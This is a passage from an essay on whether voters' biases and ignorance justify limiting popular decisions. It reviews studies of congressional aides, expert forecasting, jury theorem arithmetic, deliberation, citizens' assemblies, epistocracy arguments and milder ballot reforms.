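Representatives also need to know what the public wants. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, asked 101 senior congressional aides to estimate support for five policies in their member's district or state, then compared the answers with estimates from large opinion surveys. Of the aides, 91% underestimated support for background checks on gun sales, and 78% underestimated support for limits on carbon dioxide.

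Fewer than a tenth of the aides invited took part, so their offices may not be typical. Part of the underestimate may also arise because support for background checks was between 73% and 95%, depending on the district, which left little room to guess too high. That cannot explain the errors about repealing President Obama's health-care law, which had between 39% and 69% support and for which every Democratic aide guessed too low and nearly every Republican aide too high.

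Aides whose offices had more contact with business and conservative groups were less accurate. Aides who expected a close election were generally no more accurate than the rest. In an experiment, aides considered letters from businesses more representative of their constituents' views than letters from ordinary constituents. About 45% of aides had changed their mind about a bill after a group gave money to their member, according to a question designed to conceal individual answers.

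People outside Congress make the same mistake. In the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* (2024), Alexander Furnas reports that government officials, lobbyists and media figures believe public opinion is closer to their own views than it is. American foreign-policy leaders have consistently underestimated public support for an active role in the world. Letting these groups make more decisions might improve the technical quality of those decisions, but it would also give more weight to mistaken ideas of what the public wants.

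### Expert forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 experts who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. The experts estimated the probability of events such as a government falling or a country's debt growing. Tetlock reported in 2005 that the average expert did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same chance, and worse than simple statistical rules. Experts were about as accurate outside their own field as in it. The most accurate experts drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily, while those who explained everything with one big theory did worse.

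The experts clearly beat university students who worked from short briefings, a result that accounts of this study often leave out. Knowing something about politics helped, but specialist knowledge added little. This supports consulting informed people to some extent, but gives much less support for handing power to a small group of specialists.

Forecasters can also improve. From 2011 to 2015, Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. They scored each forecast by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so lower scores were better. If an event happened, a forecast of 80% scored (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and one of 60% scored 0.16. Less than an hour of training in techniques such as checking how often similar events had happened before improved scores by 6% to 11% in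 each of the four years. Working in teams also improved scores.

Combining forecasts also improved accuracy, particularly when the researchers moved the average further from 50%. If many people with different pieces of evidence each put the chance of an event at 70%, their combined evidence probably justifies a higher figure. One simple adjustment squares the odds, which turns 70% into 84%.

These volunteers liked forecasting and were better educated than most voters, so the results do not show what training would do for an electorate. Tetlock's questions also had answers that everyone could eventually check, unlike questions of value such as how high taxes should be.

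### How individual errors combine

Condorcet's jury theorem, described in the first section, shows how a large group can outperform its members. If an odd number of people, n, are each right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of n. With 10,001 voters and p = 0.51, the expected number of correct votes is about 5,100, with a standard deviation of 50. A majority needs 5,001, which is two standard deviations lower, so the majority is right about 98% of the time.

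| Number of voters | Majority right if p = 0.51 | Majority right if p = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 58% | 42% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |

A panel of 11 independent experts who are each right 70% of the time reaches the right decision 92% of the time. It would do slightly worse than 10,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time, but far better than the same number who are each right 49% of the time. Which body should decide therefore depends on whether voters lean the wrong way, as well as on whether experts are individually better.

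Adding voters cannot correct a bias that voters share. Suppose 10% of voters are informed and all back candidate A. If the other 90% split evenly, A wins with 55%. A loses if more than 55.6% of the others favour B, since 55.6% of 90% is half the total vote. A bias of only about d = 0.12, on the conversion used earlier, would move the uninformed voters from an even split to that point, provided it affects all of them in the same direction. The 1.5 points that Californian candidates gain from being listed first on the ballot would not be enough to defeat A.

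A related problem arises when even a few voters rely on the same source. Suppose 5% of the 10,001 voters, who are each right 51% of the time, start following one newspaper. The others split so evenly that the newspaper's readers nearly always decide the result. If the newspaper is right on 60% of questions, the majority will be right about 60% of the time instead of 98%. But a newspaper that is right 90% of the time can help an electorate whose members are each right only 49% of the time, raising the majority's success rate from 2% to about 90%.

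Correlated bias does more damage than ignorance, because shared mistakes don't cancel out the way random guesses mostly do. Knowing which sources voters share, and how often those sources are right, is more useful for judging an electorate than knowing how many facts each voter knows. Politicians and experts can share mistakes too, and a small panel whose members trained at the same universities may have far fewer independent opinions than members.

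### When discussion helps

Discussion makes people's judgements less independent, but it also lets them correct one another. It works best when people can recognise the right answer once somebody explains it. In a 1998 study by David Moshman and Molly Geil, 9% of students working alone solved a well-known logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule, compared with 75% of small groups that talked it through.

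Political questions seldom have an answer that one member of a group can prove to the others. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie arranged discussions of climate policy, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions among residents of two Colorado cities. People in the groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal, and people in the groups from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. Members of each group also agreed with one another more after the discussions, even when they gave their views anonymously.

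Sharing estimates within a party can move its members closer to the truth. In 2019 Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions on which the parties tend to disagree. Participants gave a numerical estimate, saw estimates from other members of their own party and could then revise their answer. Members of both parties became more accurate, and the gap between the parties' estimates narrowed.

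A group's average estimate can become more accurate if the people furthest from the truth revise their answers the most. Suppose the true figure is 10 and three people guess 10, 12 and 32, an average of 18. If the first two keep their answers and the third moves halfway to the average, to 25, the new average is 15.7. If all three had moved halfway, their answers would have been closer together, but the average would still have been 18.

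The Colorado groups exchanged arguments about what the government should do, while Becker and colleagues' participants exchanged only numbers on matters of fact. Reminders of party conflict can also undo the benefit. In 2018 Douglas Guilbeault, Becker and Centola had Democrats and Republicans interpret a graph of Arctic sea ice. Seeing each other's estimates made them more accurate, but not when the screen also showed the parties' logos.

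### Citizens' assemblies

Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies are designed to let people benefit from discussion without moving toward more extreme views. Drawing members by lot brings together people with different views, and trained moderators run the discussion.

The 2019 event America in One Room brought more than 500 registered voters together for a long weekend of discussion. James Fishkin and colleagues compared them with a control group and reported large changes in participants' opinions. Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on the most divisive proposals and disliked each other less. The result suggests that the polarisation in Colorado came from who took part and how the discussion was run, not from discussion as such. But agreement does not prove better judgement, since two parties can also agree on a mistaken compromise.

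Researchers know less about how long such changes last, because most events end with a survey on the final day. Fishkin's team found that participants' voting still differed significantly from the control group's about a year later. The team attributes this to greater engagement with politics, which can outlast a change of opinion on any particular policy.

The effects of deliberation do not automatically reach people who did not take part. In 2004 a citizens' assembly in British Columbia spent most of a year studying electoral systems and recommended a new one by 146 votes to 7. In the referendum that followed, 57.7% of voters supported the change, just short of the required 60%. When the province voted again in 2009, support fell to 39%.

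### How quickly policy follows opinion

Even a large error in public opinion does harm only if it affects what governments do. In 2018, Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw examined whether opinion affects policy, using eight decades of data on American states. State policy later moved in a liberal direction where the public was more liberal, and in a conservative direction where it was more conservative. The link was stronger on social issues than on economic ones. But policy moved in small steps, which added up to large changes only over many years.

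Changes in which party held power explained only a fraction of the movement, so most of it seems to have come from politicians adapting while in office. They could do this even if their staff misjudge public opinion as badly as the congressional survey suggests, because a politician can learn from protests or a bad election that a policy is unpopular without knowing the percentage who oppose it. Caughey and Warshaw found no sign that states with direct democracy were more responsive, which agrees with Lax and Phillips's finding that initiatives had little effect on how often law matched opinion.

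A slow response to public opinion protects policy from short-lived errors better than from lasting ones. Suppose that each year policy closes 5% of the gap between itself and public opinion, a rate invented for illustration. A scare that shifts opinion by 10 points for one year would move policy by half a point. A false belief that shifts opinion by the same amount for 20 years would move policy by 6.4 points. If the public then corrected the belief, policy would still be 2.3 points off after another 20 years.

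## Whether the evidence supports limiting popular decisions

If a lasting public mistake can misdirect policy for decades, that raises the question of whether someone other than the public should decide. Writers who want to limit popular decisions disagree about who should decide instead, and their proposals need different kinds of evidence.

### A right to competent government

Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, starts with juries. Suppose jurors ignore a trial and convict anyway, or convict because of a conspiracy theory or because the defendant is a Muslim. Brennan holds that the state may not enforce such a verdict, even if the defendant is guilty. He generalises this into a "competence principle", under which it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects greatly by force, on the basis of a decision made incompetently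 or for morally unreasonable reasons. Because governments do these things to people who cannot opt out, and voters choose governments, Brennan concludes that citizens have a right to competent voters.

The philosopher David Estlund objects that knowing more does not entitle anyone to rule, just as a nutritionist may not force a diet on other people. Brennan replies that his argument requires only the claim that incompetent people should not hold power over others. He adds that restricting the vote would probably give better results, "though we do not know for sure".

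In *Against Democracy* he discusses several ways to put this into practice:

- a test that people must pass to vote
- extra votes for people who qualify
- a council of experts that can veto laws
- a lottery that gives the vote to a random sample of citizens, who first receive training
- a "simulated oracle", which follows a statistical estimate of what the public would want if fully informed

The oracle would base government decisions on the kind of calculation Bartels made about past elections, but such estimates can shrink by half or more when researchers change the method.

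Brennan's principle applies to everyone who holds power. Politicians are about as susceptible to the wording of the disease problem as other people, so if that makes voters incompetent, it makes legislators incompetent too. It is also hard to tell how a voter reached a decision, whereas Brennan stipulates that the jurors in his cases admit what they did. A voter who fails a test may still have chosen sensibly. Brennan's own example is Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates but follows a clever and reasonable sister. He grants that a test could wrongly exclude her and that reasonable people could object to any pass mark, but considers this a smaller injustice than rule by incompetent voters.

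### Errors that cost the voter nothing

Caplan argues that people indulge in political errors because doing so costs them almost nothing. Suppose a tariff would cost a voter $1,000 a year, and the chance that their vote decides the matter is one in ten million. Voting for the tariff then costs them a hundredth of a cent a year on average, so a voter who likes to blame foreigners has little financial reason to vote against it. A shopper who refuses to buy imports, by contrast, pays more every time. Caplan therefore wants to leave more decisions to markets, where in his view people pay a "user fee" for irrationality.

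The calculation is different for a voter who cares about other people. If the tariff would cost 100 million people $1,000 each, a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the matter is worth $10,000 to the country. But that voter still faces no personal penalty for being wrong, so the incentive to think carefully depends on conscience.

Having their own money at stake does not reliably stop people from making mistakes. Most drivers in New Jersey and Pennsylvania kept whichever insurance policy was the default, even though they were spending their own money, and Grether and Plott found more preference reversals when they used real stakes. Christiano points out that buyers and sellers who make foolish economic decisions can also harm everyone else, as happened in the financial crisis.

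Somin's alternative is to let people choose their government by moving. A family choosing between two towns decides where it will live, so it has a reason to compare their schools and taxes. He would make government smaller and more local, so voters would have fewer issues to follow and more places to choose from. He admits that the benefits probably vary between issues and countries. Moving does not solve climate change, and many people cannot afford it. People who stay may also face local ballots without party labels, where the order of the names has more influence on votes.

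The political theorist Samuel Bagg, in *The Power of the Multitude*, objects that limits on government can protect people who are already powerful. Between 1897 and 1937 the United States Supreme Court repeatedly struck down redistributive laws that wide majorities supported, and southern politicians long used states' rights to defend white supremacy. Bagg accepts that some decentralisation makes it harder for a faction to take over the state, but he expects that if a government can't curb concentrated wealth, the rich will eventually control it. Evidence that voters are ignorant does not show whether limits on government make such a takeover more or less likely.

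### Less competition, or a duty to prepare

Some recent proposals depend less on the claim that voters are ignorant. In *Defensible Democratic Meritocracy*, Tong (2025) is more worried about elections that divide a society into hostile camps, especially when the winner controls a powerful state. In his system, the public would elect a legislature by proportional representation. Ministers would pass examinations and work up through lower posts, and panels of randomly chosen citizens would review their records and decide on promotions. Tong presents this as an ideal that no existing government fully matches.

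The random panels are meant to solve a problem with purer forms of meritocracy. Bagg argues that leaders who judge their subordinates' merit can gradually fill every post with allies, and he thinks Xi Jinping used an anti-corruption campaign in this way before removing his own term limit in 2018. The panels would make this harder, but somebody would still have to set the examinations and decide which records the panels see. Research on voters' biases cannot show whether combining meritocratic selection with random panels would work.

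*Political Equality and Epistemic Constraints on Voting* (Giavazzi, 2024) defends conditions on voting without claiming that they would improve decisions. Housemates who agree to clean a house together can each complain if another makes no effort, and Giavazzi thinks voters likewise owe one another a responsible contribution to a shared decision. In his 2026 post on the Blog of the APA, *Citizens’ Accountability and Epistemic Constraints on Voting*, he suggests making the right to vote conditional on periodic training, with no test.

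This argument would hold even if voters' errors cancelled out, so evidence about the size of those errors gives it little support. It depends on seeing a vote as a statement about what the community should do, and people who see voting mainly as a way to protect their interests have no reason to accept that. Compulsory training would be harder for a carer or a shift worker than for someone with free evenings, and Giavazzi himself warns that politicians could take control of the training and use it to exclude particular groups.

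### Whether better-informed voters would choose better

The most knowledgeable students in Taber and Lodge's study were also the most biased in how they treated political arguments. In *Against Epistocracy* (2019), Paul Gunn argues that experts might do as much damage as ordinary voters, because political knowledge is linked to dogmatism and social scientists disagree with one another.

The philosopher Adam Gibbons replies in *Is Epistocracy Irrational?* that the studies provide little evidence about real experts. Taber and Lodge measured knowledge with a 17-question quiz, and an Italian study used only three questions. Gibbons concedes that no good evidence shows experts reason better about politics than the people who scored well on these quizzes. But he points out that knowledge may not cause the dogmatism, because strong partisans have reasons both to follow politics and to defend their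 side. Taber and Lodge found that their less informed participants were no more moderate in their views than the better informed ones.

His other answer is to select people for rationality as well as knowledge, by checking whether they change their minds when the evidence warrants it and can state an opponent's case fairly. Gibbons thinks such checks are feasible for a small council but probably too expensive for a whole electorate, so he accepts that plural voting and restricted suffrage may be unworkable. He has more confidence in institutions whose record can be examined. The economist Garett Jones credits independent central banks with lower inflation and fewer financial crises, and appointed city treasurers with better management than elected ones. But Gibbons takes no position on whether Jones reads the data correctly, and well-governed places may be more likely to set up such institutions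 in the first place. His reply is therefore a much better defense of expert bodies than of taking votes away from people.

Henry Farrell, Hugo Mercier and Melissa Schwartzberg argue that Brennan, Caplan and Somin rely on outdated psychology. They discuss the backfire effect, which later studies mostly failed to find, and Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, in which people judged the length of lines after hearing others deliberately give the same wrong answer. Many gave that answer too, which Brennan cites as evidence that people cower before a unanimous group. But almost nobody was swayed when they could answer privately, as voters do. Farrell and colleagues also argue that people who defend their own side can still recognise a good argument from the other, so it matters a lot how a group is organised.

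The critics do not claim that groups always decide well. Their criticism weakens the idea that voters cannot learn, but it does little to weaken Caplan's survey evidence that many people share the same economic mistakes.

Even unbiased voters can choose badly. In *Rational Incompetence of Voters*, Susumu Cato (2025) imagines voters who follow Bayes' rule perfectly and receive no misleading information. In one of his examples, a candidate may have dementia, but few voters would have a chance to notice. Suppose the candidate is equally likely to be fit or unfit for office. With Cato's numbers, each voter independently has a 30% chance of seeing a warning sign if the candidate is unfit and a 10% chance if the candidate is fit.

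A voter who sees the sign should put the chance that the candidate is unfit at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75% and vote against, while a voter who doesn't see it should put the chance at 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.9) = 44% and vote in favour.

| True state of the candidate | Votes in favour | Votes against | Result under majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | 90% | 10% | Wins, correctly |
| Unfit | 70% | 30% | Wins, wrongly |

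Each voter has a 60% chance of being right before seeing any evidence, but a large electorate always elects the candidate and so is right only 50% of the time. Limiting the vote to rational people would not help, because all these voters are already rational. Cato concludes that the problem affects epistocracy as well as democracy. The fault in this example lies in the voting rule, since requiring 80% support would give the right result almost every time. In a real election, though, nobody would know which threshold to set.

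### Who would write the test

A voting test would exclude some groups more than others, and the choice of questions would affect which groups failed, as it does in political quizzes. According to Bagg, Brennan expects his standards to disqualify black American women in especially large numbers. Brennan replies that disadvantaged people cannot vote in ways that serve their interests without "tremendous social scientific knowledge", and suggests giving extra weight to the votes of minority members who do qualify. Estlund worries that the people who pass may share hidden prejudices that do more harm than their knowledge does good.

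Bagg answers that people do not need to understand a policy to support a party that protects them. They can follow leaders they trust, who would often pass any test for voting. He also notes that Brennan admits that taking the vote from all black Americans would help others exploit them, which is hard to explain if their votes do nothing for them.

The people in power would have a strong interest in how the test was written. Brennan himself guesses that Democrats would favour either a very low or a very high educational requirement, while Republicans would prefer one in the middle, such as a high-school diploma. If a party with 51% of the vote chose a test that disqualified 10% of its own supporters and 30% of its opponents, its share would rise to 57%. Bagg calls this "epistemic gerrymandering". Ordinary gerrymandering moves voters between districts, but this kind removes them from the electorate,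 which makes it easier for the winners to rewrite the test again.

Bagg also expects parties to spend heavily on coaching their supporters to pass. In the American South, officials made literacy tests almost impossible to pass and in practice applied them only to black citizens. Brennan accepts that politicians might abuse a test but says nobody can know whether the benefits would be worth it without trying. Bagg thinks the likely gains are too small to justify the risk. Voters choose between parties, often out of group loyalty, so a better score may have little effect on the quality of their votes.

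Bagg defends equal votes without assuming that voters judge well. He argues that rulers who might lose the next election have a reason to respect the courts and the opposition, because they may soon need the same protection themselves. Universal suffrage stops them from choosing who can vote them out. His argument rests on incentives and history, and he allows that an unelected government might sometimes perform better. But if he is right about the danger of letting rulers choose their voters, unequal votes could do more harm than good even if they improved decisions.

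This is a clearer case for elections than for referendums. Citizens' initiatives can bypass a legislature that serves a few interests, but rich interests can write ballot measures too, as insurers and betting companies did in California.

### What voters need to be able to do

Klein and Porter, writing in September 2025, complain that critics of voters rarely say what voters need competence for. They connect each of their three values to a different ability:

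| Value | What citizens need |
|---|---|
| Reliability | A roughly accurate grasp of the facts in dispute |
| Accountability | The ability to connect politicians' decisions with their results |
| Inclusive equality | An accurate idea of fellow citizens' motives, and acceptance of democratic rules |

They conclude that citizens are capable of all three. As evidence, they cite the success of factual corrections, the slow movement of state policy towards public opinion, and an experiment in which 23 of 25 interventions reduced hostility between American partisans. Americans' support for political violence was very low when researchers asked about specific acts and allowed for inattentive answers, although earlier surveys had suggested that many would support it.

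Much of this evidence shows what people can do when a researcher helps them. Most voters never see the corrections they need, and the effects of corrections often fade within weeks. Policy can also follow public opinion without voters knowing who caused what. Klein and Porter themselves report that people who accept bad economic news often excuse their own party. They find little evidence of elite manipulation, but their strongest evidence concerns general elections. Campaigns have larger effects on ballot measures, which Klein and Porter attribute mostly to voters gaining useful information, although the campaigns may be misleading. The largest experiments on AI persuasion appeared after their article.

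They also say little about whether voters' errors lean in one direction. A public that could easily learn the true cost of foreign aid may go on overestimating it for decades. Their case against restricting the vote is stronger. To defend democracy as reliable, they need to show only that it is more reliable than the alternatives, which can be true even if voters fall well short of ideal.

### Choosing against one's own interests

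Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". This standard works well when people are mistaken about how to get what they want, as when a parent who wants healthy children votes against fluoridation for fear of poison. The standard is harder to apply when preferences depend on wording. A person who answers the disease problem differently under its two wordings has given two judgements, and the standard does not determine which one counts.

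The economist Robert Sugden argues that people may have no true preference beneath the choices that biases affect. In a 2016 article, he, Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux imagined a customer who chooses cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter and fruit when it is not. Behavioural economists tend to ask what the customer would choose with perfect information, attention and self-control. But a perfect reasoner could still want the cake more when it is in front, and logic does not determine how much anyone should want cake. An adviser who says the customer "really" wants fruit may just be expressing their own view.

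Sunstein replied in 2018 that the standard gives a clear answer in many cases, such as when people already know what they want or ask for help with self-control. He conceded that it may not give a single answer when the nudge shapes what people later prefer.

In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed an approach that limits the guesswork by relying only on choices that stay the same under different descriptions. It can identify what people in the organ donation experiment wanted if they would have made the same choice under either default, but not if they went along with whichever default they saw. Someone who overrides the choice of people in the second group cannot claim to know what they want. Sugden would rather judge policies by the opportunities they give people, but that is less helpful in a referendum, where everyone has to live with the same result.

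People can vote against their financial interest without making a mistake. A rich person may support higher taxes out of fairness, and a poor person may oppose a benefit on principle. Researchers need to know voters' aims to show that a vote defeats them, which is why the San Diego study of renewable energy compared people's votes with a goal they had stated. Brennan's argument avoids this difficulty because it concerns the harm voters do to others.

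### Remedies, from mild to severe

Milder remedies can be justified with fewer of the five steps in the argument from bias. Only remedies that take decisions away from voters depend on the last two steps, which are that someone else would err less and that the gain would outweigh the loss.

| Remedy | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Clearer ballots and tested questions | People err because of how the ballot presents the choice |
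| A citizens' assembly before a vote | People err, and advice from the assembly helps |
| Two votes on the same proposal | Errors lean the same way, are large enough to matter and fade between the votes |
| Taking a subject off the ballot, or delegating it to officials | All five steps, for that subject |
| Leaving more to markets or to local government | All five steps, for each decision moved |
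| A voting test or unequal votes | All five steps, for elections as a whole |

Rotating candidates' names, printing party labels and testing questions in advance leave every decision with the public, so these reforms can be justified without showing that someone else would choose better. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* makes political parties responsible for ensuring competent decisions, since voters can easily choose competently if every party offers a sound programme. That would reduce the harm from ignorance, but the proposal does not explain how to get parties to offer such programmes.

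An assembly can advise voters without replacing them. Starting in 2010, Oregon gave panels of about two dozen randomly chosen voters several days to study a ballot measure and write a page about it for the official voters' guide. Kristinn Már and John Gastil reported in 2020 that reading these pages made people's beliefs about the measures more accurate, even when the facts were unwelcome to their side. The benefit depends on voters reading the page and on the panel getting fair briefings.

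A second vote gives people time to correct a mistake, but it can let a government repeat a referendum until it wins. Nevada avoids this by requiring citizens' constitutional amendments to pass at two successive general elections. In 2022 its voters approved a plan for open primaries and ranked-choice voting with about 53%, and in 2024 they rejected it by a similar margin. The rule favours the status quo. If each vote independently has a 20% chance of reaching the wrong result, requiring two approvals cuts the chance of passing a bad proposal from 20% to 4%, but raises the chance of rejecting a good one from 20% to 36%.

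Removing a subject from popular votes requires evidence about that subject. The Swiss naturalisation rulings are a strong case for removal, and voters still elected the councils that took over the decisions. Fluoridation is a weaker case because towns that held referendums may have been more hostile to fluoridation to begin with.

Delegation makes most sense when a question is mainly about facts and competent execution. Jones suggests that Congress could settle the broad aims of taxation and leave the details to an expert board. An elected legislature can take such powers back if the experts do badly, which makes delegation less risky. A voting test would be much harder to undo, because the people it excluded could not vote to repeal it.
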